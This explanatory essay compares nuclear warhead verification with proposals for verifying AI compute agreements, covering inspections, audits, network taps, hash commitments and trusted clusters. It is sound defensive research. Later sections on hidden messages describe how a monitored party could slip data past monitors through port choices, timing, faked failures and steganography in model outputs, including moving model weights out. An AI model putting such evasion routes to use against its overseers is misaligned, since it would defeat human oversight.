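0.15 ÷ 0.06 = 2.5 kg of plutonium-239, or about 2.65 kg in all.

With a threshold of 2 kilograms, the green light comes on and the figure of 2.65 stays in the box.

A threshold close to the warhead's true plutonium mass reveals that mass, but one far below it lets the host pass the test with a piece of plutonium that is not a warhead and keep the warhead. The parties also have to fix the threshold permanently, because an inspector who could adjust it between tests could soon narrow down the true mass.

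A template check is much harder to fool. The computer records the radiation from one warhead that both sides accept as genuine, then compares other items with that recording. A lump of plutonium of the right mass but the wrong shape should fail. However, the recording contains detailed secrets, so someone has to store it for years where the host can't alter it and the inspector can't read it. The inspector also needs a reason to believe that the first warhead was real. One solution is to take it from a deployed missile chosen without warning, since a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence.

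No treaty yet requires a state to prove that a sealed object is a genuine warhead, so the evidence about these devices comes from trials. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning about the weapons. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation an attribute system that measured a real weapon component. Russian scientists at Sarov built another, which checked for plutonium, for weapons-grade isotopes and for a mass above 2 kilograms. They demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended without any agreement to use such monitoring. By the time the devices could do the measurement, the governments had lost interest.

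Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. It was unusual because Norway has no nuclear weapons and could not be allowed to learn anything about how to make them. The partners jointly designed a simple gamma-ray detector with an information barrier and rehearsed its use. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host, the British playing the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. They did not find a way for both sides to trust the detector. A host will not release equipment that has measured a real warhead, since it might contain secret information, and an inspector who can't examine the detector afterwards has only the host's word that its result was genuine.

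*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) similarly concludes from this work that electronic barriers are inherently open to tampering by the host and snooping by the inspector, and that it has so far been hard to build one that both sides trust.

### Comparing warheads without recording them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using a detector that never records the secret, so that no one needs to trust a computer to hide it. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers had invented to prove statements about computations without revealing anything else.

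*ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, uses photographic film to explain how they work for warheads. The host seals a film that already carries the negative image of a warhead in a box. The parties then put the item under inspection in front of the box and irradiate it, which adds a positive image to the film. If the item matches, the two images cancel and the film comes out a uniform grey. The host can let the inspector look at this film because it contains no picture of a warhead.

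The actual proposal uses neutrons and an array of detectors, each of which acts like one pixel of the film. A neutron source stands on one side of the item and the detectors on the other, and each detector counts the neutrons that get through. The arithmetic for a single pixel runs as follows. The parties agree publicly that the final count should be 5,000, which is what the detector would register with nothing in the way. Behind the reference warhead it would register about 3,000, a number that only the host knows. The host therefore exposes the detector beforehand, in private, until it holds about 2,000 counts. This is the preload. A matching item adds about 3,000 more:

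2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000, give or take 71.

The 71 is the square root of 5,000, the usual random scatter when counting independent events such as neutrons. A fake that lets through only 2,700 would give:

2,000 + 2,700 = 4,700.

That is 300 too few, or about four standard deviations, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance less than once in 30,000 readings. A better fake would be harder to detect. If it let through 2,950, the shortfall would be less than one standard deviation, and the parties would need 36 times as many neutrons to see it as clearly. They must therefore decide in advance the smallest difference they need to detect.

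The preload has to be random as well as secret. If the host could set it to exactly 2,000 every time, all the scatter in the final count would come from the 3,000 neutrons that passed through the warhead, and would equal the square root of 3,000, or 55. An inspector with a few dozen readings could notice that the scatter was 55 instead of 71, square it, and recover the secret number. When the preload also comes from a neutron source, it has its own scatter, and the two combine to give 71 whatever the warhead looks like. The inspector could have produced the same numbers with a random number generator, and in this sense the result contains no knowledge. Philippe and colleagues point out that the host also has to measure its warheads many times before preparing the preloads. Otherwise the error in that first measurement would recur in every preload and could leak information over a long series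 of inspections.

A secret preload gives the host an obvious way to cheat. It can prepare a doctored preload of 2,300 to go with the fake, and the fake will then end at 5,000. For this reason the inspector decides at random which preload goes with which item. With one reference and one fake, the possible final counts are:

| Item | Honest preload (2,000) | Doctored preload (2,300) |
|---|---|---|
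| Reference (3,000) | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Fake (2,700) | 4,700 | 5,000 |

Half the time the inspector happens to choose the pairing that the host hoped for, and both items pass. The other half, both fail.

More items improve the odds. Philippe and colleagues work out the host's best strategies for *n* items, including the reference. Surprisingly, a moderate amount of cheating is a poor choice. With ten items, five fakes and five doctored preloads, the host's pairing comes up only once in 252 attempts. With one fake, or with nine, it comes up once in ten. If the measurement itself would also miss a mismatch with probability β, the chance of escaping is at most:

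1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*).

For ten items and a β of 10 per cent, the host's chance is 19 per cent. If the inspector repeats the test with fresh preloads and a fresh random choice, and the rounds are independent, that chance falls to 3.6 per cent after two rounds and 0.7 per cent after three.

Secrecy is guaranteed only if the host follows the rules. If the item doesn't match its preload, the images don't cancel and some of the object's features appear in the result. That helps deter cheating, but an honest host who misaligns a genuine warhead could also expose part of its design. Secrecy also depends on the inspector's tools. Philippe and colleagues assume that the inspector can only count what the detectors show, and can't measure the slight radioactivity that neutrons leave in the detectors themselves.

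### What the experiments have shown

Philippe and colleagues built a small version. They used tubes of tiny superheated droplets instead of electronic detectors. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and anyone can count the bubbles in a photograph, so there is no software to tamper with. The inspector can choose some detectors to take home and test, and can have others compressed to remove the bubbles, then exposed again to check that they still work.

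Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead. The team placed seven detectors behind them and used neutrons of one energy from one direction. They tested one matching arrangement and four altered ones, ten times each, with an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. Measurements of the matching arrangement were consistent with a flat result, and the method could distinguish arrangements that differed significantly from the reference. The detectors varied in sensitivity by 3.7 per cent, more than the 2.9 per cent of random scatter expected at that count, so the team had to correct for each detector. A real inspection would face the same problem with many more detectors, and the parties would have to agree on the corrections.

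Measurements with neutrons of a single energy can also fail to distinguish two materials that block them equally well. Some researchers have therefore turned to resonances, energies at which one isotope absorbs strongly and neighbouring isotopes don't. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated this with slower neutrons and a hollow sphere of fissile material, and found that a comparison could authenticate the object without revealing much about its enrichment or shape. In a 2018 experiment, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a related method, based on high-energy photons, to distinguish stand-ins containing depleted uranium from fakes. A 2019 experiment tested the neutron version on objects made of other metals.

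These experiments show that the physics works on simple objects in a laboratory, but none of them used a warhead. A warhead contains explosives and electronics, varies slightly from unit to unit, and sits in a military building whose owner is wary of inspectors. Small differences between genuine warheads could cause false alarms. They could also leak information, because the images would not cancel perfectly.

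### From warheads to workloads

Much of this carries over to computation. The parties can agree on a narrow question and let a machine examine the secret. The Prover can also commit to its evidence before it knows what the Verifier will test, as the host does with its preloads. If the test is then chosen at random, any false evidence risks being caught. An AI developer could commit to its records in the same way, using a cryptographic fingerprint. Zero-knowledge proofs were first developed for computation, and the warhead researchers borrowed the idea.

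Help Net Security notes that computing leaves a measurable footprint, so it goes a little too far in arguing that AI has no physical signal comparable to a warhead's neutrons. Chips draw power and produce heat, though these are a much better guide to how heavily the chips are being used than to what they are computing. Model weights are neither rare nor radioactive, the two properties that Baker says make uranium and plutonium unusually easy to track.

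The bigger difference is that a warhead is a fixed object, while a workload is a process that leaves only records behind. A warhead that passes a test on Monday and goes into a sealed container is the same warhead on Friday. Its host can't change the neutron count without changing the warhead or interfering with the detector, but a Prover's own computers write the records of its workloads and can write false ones. If workload monitoring fails for a month, inspectors also have nothing like the uranium inventory to go back and weigh.

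Workloads can also be copied. Once inspectors have watched a warhead being destroyed, it is gone from the arsenal, but a model with a terabyte of weights can be sent over an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 14 minutes, so inspecting or deleting one copy proves nothing about any others. Inspectors also usually have no reference to compare a workload with, because a developer has little reason to carry out the same training run twice, whereas warheads of one type are supposed to be nearly identical.

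The parties can copy a workload's records exactly, which they can't do with a warhead. This helps the Verifier in one way, because the parties can put the copy on a neutral computer that neither controls alone, rerun part of the work and compare the results.

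## What could human inspectors check at an AI facility?

Baker and colleagues list a neutral computer for rerunning declared work among the things that still have to be built, so if two governments agreed on inspections next month, they would have to send people. These inspectors could check where the chips are and whether they are off, but they would have to read the Prover's records to find out what the chips compute. Proposals for human inspection differ mainly in how they deal with this need to read the records.

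### An inspection with existing tools

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in the *Summary* of its verification work that inspectors with access to a data centre could almost immediately count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. MIRI, a research group in California, wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people.

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, eight to a server. The inspectors pick 300 servers at random from the declaration and go to find them. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, perhaps because the host has moved those chips to a hidden site, the chance of picking at least one false entry is:

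1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 per cent.

That check tests only whether the listed chips exist. To look for chips missing from the list, inspectors have to open racks of their own choice and check whether the chips inside appear in the declaration. The count reveals the site's capacity, which both sides have already agreed to disclose.

Serial numbers make it harder for a host to show inspectors the same chips at two sites. A host can print false labels, so inspectors would want to compare the numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, which would show if a number belongs to another customer. Those records also show who supplied the host and when, which a state that bought chips despite another state's export controls will not want to reveal.

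Inspectors can examine a facility's network cables to judge whether its chips could be used together for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If a site is only allowed to answer users' requests, inspectors can check that no fast cables join one group of servers to another. This reveals the network's layout, which gives clues to the company's training methods, unless the treaty prescribes the layout and both sides know it in advance. The check may become less reliable as methods for training over slow connections improve.

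Inspectors can then seal the servers, as the IAEA seals containers of nuclear material. A seal reveals no protected information, but a data centre is busier than a uranium store. If 5 per cent of 100,000 chips failed each year, technicians would replace 5,000, or about 14 a day, and every repair would break a seal. The inspectors would have to live nearby, or the host would have to save up repairs for agreed days. A host could also report working chips as broken and remove them, so Scher and colleagues would count every chip reported broken as working until officials have supervised its destruction.

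Cameras at the doors and loading bays show whether anyone has moved servers between visits. They also record who works at the site and when, and a badly placed camera could record what is on the screens.

Inspectors can learn little from a power meter about what chips are computing, so it is most useful for checking that the chips are switched off. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The site draws about 140 megawatts at full load, and when the host switches the chips off, the reading should fall to what the lights and offices need. An unexplained megawatt could power about 700 chips. Inspectors can also lock and seal the circuit breakers and feel whether the machines are cold.

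Confirming that chips are off is the most convincing of these checks, and it exposes almost nothing because there is no computation to observe, but the host loses the use of the chips. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them turn back on.

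Inspectors can also talk to the staff, and agreed questions limit what the answers expose. An engineer can answer "Did you work on any job that is not on this list?" without describing a single method. "What did you work on in March?" is a better question for catching a liar, because inspectors can compare several people's answers, but it also invites people to explain the company's research. Baker and colleagues regard interviews as simple and well precedented, but of unclear value, because everything depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Suppose 50 of a company's 2,000 employees know about a hidden training run, the inspectors interview 200 people at random, and anyone who knows has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away. The chance of discovery is:

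1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)⁵⁰ = 22 per cent.

That is worth having, but a determined government might accept the risk. Better lie detectors would raise the figure, though governments could also abuse them.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

None of these steps would show whether a running chip was doing permitted work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes letting American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI companies to check this. They would work alongside the staff, with permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The article calls this Whole-Lab Inspection and argues that it could enforce an international slowdown now, without any new inventions.

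According to the article, most AI companies already capture employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments, so inspectors would need little more than an account with read-only access to everything. But these are the Prover's own records, and a government that wanted to cheat could omit certain jobs from the system it gives inspectors. Having inspectors on site would make such cheating riskier, because they might notice that chips listed as idle were hot, or hear engineers discussing a project that appears in no log.

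The article also assumes that inspectors who can see all this could enforce detailed limits. To stop AI systems from designing their own successors, inspectors would check whether the jobs using the most computation were research into more capable AI. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and allow further training of existing models only for approved purposes, such as medicine. The largest jobs are easy to find, but their purpose is harder to judge, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. There are also far too many records for people to read, so the article suggests that AI systems, possibly the Prover's own, search them first. If inspectors use the Prover's system, they have to trust the Prover to identify suspicious files.

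AI Frontiers argues that inspection would change little about secrecy, because states can already steal the same secrets. Researchers move between companies and post breakthroughs on internal message boards, foreign agencies can bribe or coerce them, and hackers can get in through software or hardware suppliers. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because theft is slow, partial and uncertain, while an inspector with an account sees everything every day. If each government could read the other's research at will, it would also already know whether the other was keeping to the slowdown, and would hardly need inspectors.

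The article also compares its inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted each other's warheads. Those inspectors counted covered warheads, but reading a laboratory's code and messages is closer to reading a warhead's blueprints. The leading country would permanently give up much of its lead by allowing this, even if the slowdown collapsed a year later.

To find projects outside the inspected companies, inspectors would compare the main chip makers' production and sales records with the number of declared chips, using satellite pictures and electricity data as a further check. This should work for large sites, but less well for chips that middlemen have resold or that come from a Prover's own factories, where the Prover also controls the production records. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. A 1 per cent error in the records for a country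 with five million chips could leave 50,000 chips unaccounted for, and Baker and colleagues want to catch violations that use a few thousand.

The last premise is that both governments would want such a deal, since mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and uncontrolled AI would threaten both. A government that refused could face export controls or sabotage. The article concludes that only political will is missing, but a government's willingness to make a deal depends partly on how much secrecy it would have to give up. Khrushchev was willing to sign a test ban but not to admit inspectors. If both governments came to fear AI more than they feared each other, Whole-Lab Inspection would probably be the fastest method available. It already looks workable within a single country.

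### The inspection articles in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, has more detailed rules. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, and requires approval for runs above 10²². A technical body coordinates the inspections under an Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. These are the main provisions on inspection:

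- Article IV covers training. Before a run above the lower threshold, the host must let officials examine all the code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they may not take away data or storage devices.
- Article V covers chips. Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, into declared sites. It must also hand over a register with locations, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days.
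- Article VII covers what the chips do. Monitoring is continuous and can include inspectors, cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work. Where that is not enough, the chips must stay off. Sensitive sites, such as military ones, can have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.
- Article IX covers research. The United States and China may interview researchers, whose home state may sit in, and may place auditors inside high-risk organisations.
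- Article X covers suspected violations. The host must open a suspected site within 24 hours to a team that both sides have approved, up to 20 times a year. Officials may search the people and vehicles that leave in the meantime.

A day's notice is much shorter than the five days possible under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The right to search people addresses the risk of someone carrying a model out on a drive, but not the risk of someone sending it over the network, which could take only minutes.

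A bigger weakness is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. As long as the council has only two members, either can veto an inspection of itself. An online version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, requires only a majority, but on a two-member council both members would still have to agree.

The rules on secrecy are also inconsistent. After a challenge inspection, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the technical body can ask for copies of a model during and after an approved training run, and it must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this requirement could send an American company's model to China. Such models would be fairly small, since the draft bans larger runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information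 and accept the risk because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

They are also frank about hidden sites. They think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. On their assumptions an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 1,000 hidden chips would complete a banned run in:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days.

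The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that existing models aren't doing something dangerous, such as AI research. In August 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously good enough at AI research for this to matter much. A year later, AI Frontiers put research by AI systems first among the things inspectors should restrict. Inspectors would therefore have to examine records of how companies use their finished models, and those records contain a lot of other people's data.

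### Capped and isolated auditors

Whole-Lab Inspection and MIRI's draft both let foreign experts return home after reading secrets. Baker and colleagues describe two alternatives. They credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the idea of capping how much intermediate information reaches the experts, and Harack and colleagues with the idea of physically isolating volunteers until what they know has lost its value.

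The parties could cap the number of bits an auditor receives and keep the records on a secured computer that runs the checks. The auditor would request one result at a time, using each to decide what to ask next, until the answers reached the cap. A cap of 1,000 bits would allow about 100 three-digit numbers, at 10 bits each. That is enough for accounting, such as the chip-hours of the ten largest jobs in each month, but far too little to read a suspicious program, since a single page takes about 24,000 bits uncompressed. An auditor could therefore find something odd and reach the cap before learning why. The parties could allow more bits in such cases, but then a dishonest Verifier would have a reason to claim that it had found something odd.

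The cap limits the burden on inspectors. They sleep at home and know little that anyone would bribe or threaten them to reveal, but they have to sign a verdict based on thin evidence.

Inspectors who volunteered to be isolated could read everything at the facility, including any suspicious program. They would live on a closed site without telephones and send out only a verdict on compliance. China similarly isolates the people who write its university entrance exam until students have taken it, which works because the questions only need to stay secret until a known date.

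An AI company's secrets have no such date. At the rate of progress that RAND found, new training methods after two years would be eight times as efficient as one a volunteer remembered, so a two-year stay might be long enough to protect most of the company's secrets. It would not be long enough for patients' records or military plans. If the treaty slowed research, the company's secrets would remain valuable for longer, and the volunteers would have to stay longer.

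Staffing would be difficult too. Four inspections a year, each with a new team of five isolated for two years, would keep 40 people in isolation at any time. A single team could carry out all the inspections, but each inspection would restart its two years of isolation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Few people with that expertise would give up two years of a well-paid career and return to a field that had advanced in their absence.

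Consent is the hardest problem with isolating volunteers. A volunteer whose mother falls ill in the eighth month will want to leave. Letting the volunteer go would mean letting someone who knows the secrets leave, but refusing would make the volunteer a prisoner, even if the contract required them to stay. Volunteers on the host's territory could also become hostages if the agreement broke down. Isolation might be acceptable for a few weeks, with good pay, to settle one serious accusation if the secrets involved would soon be out of date, but it seems a poor basis for routine inspection.

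### Auditors at private companies

Within one country, inspection looks more like ordinary auditing. In many industries, independent auditors review confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. In January 2026, researchers proposed a similar system called frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts would verify leading AI developers' claims about safety and security. A company can accept this more easily than a rival state can, because it can sue an auditor who leaks confidential information. But if the company also chooses and pays the auditor, the public has reason to wonder how thorough the audit will be.

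Some of this is about to start. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no date by which to finish. They may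 also struggle to keep up, since AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Auditing how a company uses its chips is a narrower task. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI research depends on it, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was monitoring. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how such an audit might work:

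1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, who ran it and, depending on the type of job, the model, code and data involved.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. In an invented example, such research takes 64 per cent of the company's computation and serving customers takes 19 per cent.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as not advancing capabilities.
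4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Checking randomly picked projects is useful. Larger projects are more likely to be picked, so if 5 per cent of the computation in this class comes from mislabelled projects, the chance that at least one of 30 picks is mislabelled is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. Someone still has to recognise the mislabelling from a description that the company wrote.

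Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the cap. Their blog post of the same title discusses a cap of 15 per cent on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that this would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year, though they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. If the 6 per cent is a share of a company's total computation, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. For a company with a million chips, the difference would be 60,000 chips.

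The public would see little more than percentages and short descriptions, but the auditor would need access to code, datasets and many of the transcripts of what users and staff asked the models. An American company can show these to an American auditor who is subject to the same courts, but a rival government would have no reason to believe the percentages unless its own experts had read the transcripts too.

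## How could a computer check secret workload records and release only a verdict?

The rival's experts would not have to read the transcripts if a computer that both sides accepted could check them and report only whether they were in order. Nobody has built such a system yet. The most detailed plan is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI in which Cankaya invites engineers to find mistakes. At a workshop in Berkeley, about 40 people from research groups, companies and think tanks mostly agreed on a similar first version, as Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

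The scheme would work in this order:

1. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, and compute short fingerprints of it.
2. The Verifier receives only the fingerprints. The Prover keeps the data, along with a list of the jobs it belongs to.
3. Later, the Verifier picks some of the fingerprints at random. The Prover has to feed the matching records into a trusted cluster, a few computers inside the Prover's own data centre that both sides have secured.
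4. The trusted cluster runs the recorded work again and compares the result with what the taps recorded.
5. Only an agreed verdict leaves the cluster.

The taps can be very simple because they only collect evidence. The trusted cluster does all the complicated analysis. The parties can also use it to run new tests on old records, so a Prover that cheats today risks being caught by better software in a few years.

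### Recording traffic at the edge

On an optical cable, the part that copies the data can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, so that some of the light passes into the second fibre. Taps are an established technology, and the operator of the German stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to record and time its network traffic.

The cost depends on which cables the parties tap. Users' requests and the model's answers travel over links to the outside world, while the chips exchange intermediate results over much faster links inside the building. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping the outside links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre. Optical taps on the inside links would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and would probably have to record random samples because there is too much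 data to capture in full. Copper cables, which are common over short distances, are harder to tap than optical ones because a tap cannot simply split the signal.

At a site that only answers users' requests, the taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips, since all the fast traffic can stay within one group. A training run may use every chip in the building, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or also record traffic on the links inside it.

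The Verifier has to rely on the tap's electronics, so the Prover has reason to fear that they send out more than fingerprints. Cankaya's draft addresses this by also splitting the outgoing fibre to give the Prover an identical copy of the signal. The Prover computes the same fingerprints from its own data and compares them with the copy to detect anything extra. The Prover also runs a relay that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at times the Prover chooses. This removes any message hidden in the light or the timing. Another splitter lets the Verifier check that the relay has changed nothing. Both sides have to inspect glass and other simple optical parts, but neither has to trust the other's chips, which might contain backdoors.

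### Fingerprints that fix a record without revealing it

The fingerprints come from a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same string. No one knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string, or to work back from a string to its input.

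Suppose the Prover's chips answer a user's question on Monday and the Verifier receives the hash of the answer. On Friday the Verifier asks for the record of that answer. If the Prover has changed even one letter, the record's hash won't match the one from Monday and the Prover fails the check. A hash used in this way is called a commitment, because it holds the Prover to a record that the Verifier has not seen.

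A Verifier could still work out the contents of a short record by guessing. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, usually from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token and the rest of the message was predictable, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a single chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could recover almost any meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens into each message, or computing each hash over about 100 messages.

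The Prover also has to store the originals. For a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of packaging around every token, Cankaya and colleagues get:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year.

Hard drives for that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of the data centre, and compression would greatly reduce the storage needed. The bigger drawback is probably that the archive would hold a year of customers' conversations, some of which the company might otherwise have deleted, and would be an obvious target for thieves.

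### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would take a second data centre about as large as the first, but a random sample is enough. The arithmetic is the same as for picking servers from a declared list. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the Verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
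|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent confidence takes 3 ÷ *f* checks. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

At a site with 100,000 chips, a few hundred checks might be enough, because the violations that Baker and colleagues want to catch would take up more than 1 per cent of the site's work. Even a stricter audit would need little hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates that about three ordinary server processors could rerun 3,200 typical requests to a large model in a day. Imitating the AI chips exactly would probably take 30 or more processors.

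These figures depend on strong assumptions, above all that a false record always fails its check. If half of the false records pass, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of catching a 1 per cent violation, instead of 95 per cent. If nine in ten pass, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

As with the warhead preloads, the Prover must commit to its records before the Verifier chooses the sample. The records must also be of equal size, or the Verifier must choose them in proportion to the chip time they represent. Otherwise, the Prover could enter a huge training run as one line among a million ordinary requests, and 3,000 random checks would have a 0.3 per cent chance of picking that line. Even with these safeguards, the formula covers only work that left a record.

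### The trusted cluster

The trusted cluster has to process the records in readable form, which makes it a target for spies, so it needs two layers of security. The Verifier guards the machines to make sure that they run the agreed programs and that the Prover hasn't rigged them to pass everything. The Prover controls what leaves the cluster, so that a machine rigged by the Verifier can't send the secrets out.

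In Cankaya's design, the trusted cluster consists of at least three small clusters built from different hardware and software. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each trust a different one. The Verifier's requests come in over a one-way link, and split fibres deliver the same records to every cluster. Each cluster works out its own verdict, and nothing leaves unless the verdicts agree. The whole installation might fit into three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a data centre.

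Rerunning AI workloads quickly requires AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to be sure they haven't been tampered with. The design therefore gives these chips only the inputs of a job. A small, simple computer keeps the recorded answer and compares it with the chips' output. A tampered chip can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

If everything is in order, the output is just the list of fingerprints that the Verifier asked about. If a record breaks the rules, the output can point to its fingerprint. There are also less clear outcomes:

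- The Prover can't produce a record, or the record doesn't match its hash. The Prover has then failed the check.
- The rerun gives a different result. The Prover may have lied about the job or the settings, or there may have been a technical fault.
- The three clusters disagree. Nothing leaves, and the parties investigate.

The Verifier could exploit the last outcome by making its own cluster fail on purpose, since each failure can convey one bit of information. So the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. A limit of one a month would let a dishonest Verifier learn 120 bits in ten years, which could matter for training methods but not for weights.

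Accidental faults would also make it harder to tell an honest Prover from a cheating one. If a fault made one honest record in 1,000 fail, a sample of 3,000 would contain three failures on average. A Prover that had also falsified 0.1 per cent of its records would have about six, but an honest Prover would have six or more in roughly one audit out of 12. The draft recommends extensive testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and an agreed procedure for disclosing more when a check fails, but it leaves that procedure to be worked out. As with refusals of access to a chemical plant, the system depends on an honest Prover being able to clear itself without revealing the secret.

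The trusted cluster could be outside the Prover's territory, and Harack and colleagues proposed a neutral data centre for such checks. One shared site would be easier to guard than one in every facility, and the Prover could not simply send in soldiers to seize it. However, the Prover's records would have to travel there, at least in encrypted form, and if the agreement collapsed, whoever controlled the site could end up with them. The two sides would also have to agree on which country was neutral. A cluster on the Prover's territory avoids these problems. If the Prover seized that cluster, it would gain little except the Verifier's equipment and test programs, and the Verifier would know at once that something was wrong. A cluster at home therefore looks easier for a secretive state to accept.

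### Messages hidden in ordinary traffic

A tap can record every message without revealing everything the messages mean. Each network message includes technical details that the sender may choose freely, and could use as a code. For example, choosing between two equally valid port numbers conveys one bit per request, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. The sender can also encode information in the timing and order of messages.

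Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway device to remove such codes. It sits on the links to the outside world and treats each message as follows:

1. It overwrites the freely chosen details with random numbers.
2. It holds messages back briefly and sends them on to a fixed schedule.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the hash to the Verifier through splitters and a relay of the kind described above.

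If one side picked the random numbers alone, it could hide a code in them. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it with a hash. After both have committed, they reveal their numbers and the device combines the two. Neither side can steer the result, because neither knows the other's number when it commits to its own.

So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built main components that run at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

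Even a perfect gateway would leave the model's answers untouched, because the users need them. If the trusted cluster accepts answers that roughly match its own, the Prover can hide information in the differences. With the best checks that allow for such differences, Cankaya and colleagues put the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. That sounds negligible, but for 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, it comes to:

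200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

A one-terabyte model could leave the building that way in under three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the Prover controls all the answers, but the gap is far larger than the others the device leaves. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Making the rerun match exactly would close the gap.

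### Getting the same result twice

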